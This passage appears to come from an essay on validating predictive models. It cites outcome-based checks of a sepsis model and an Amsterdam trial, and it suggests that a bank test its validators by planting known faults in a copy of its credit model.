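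The evidence is better for particular checks than for whole programmes. The Michigan tests of Epic's sepsis model and Amsterdam's live trial both exposed serious faults by comparing a model's output with what happened. In Amsterdam, officials were also willing to act on the result.

In the meantime, the bank can test how well its own reviews find faults. It could plant five faults in a copy of the credit model, such as a feature that uses data recorded after the prediction date, a missing value that is converted to zero, and a threshold that differs from the approved one. It would then give the copy to a validator who does not know about them. If she finds only two, the bank learns that a signed validation report offers much less protection than it seemed to, and that it should add tests for the three she missed.
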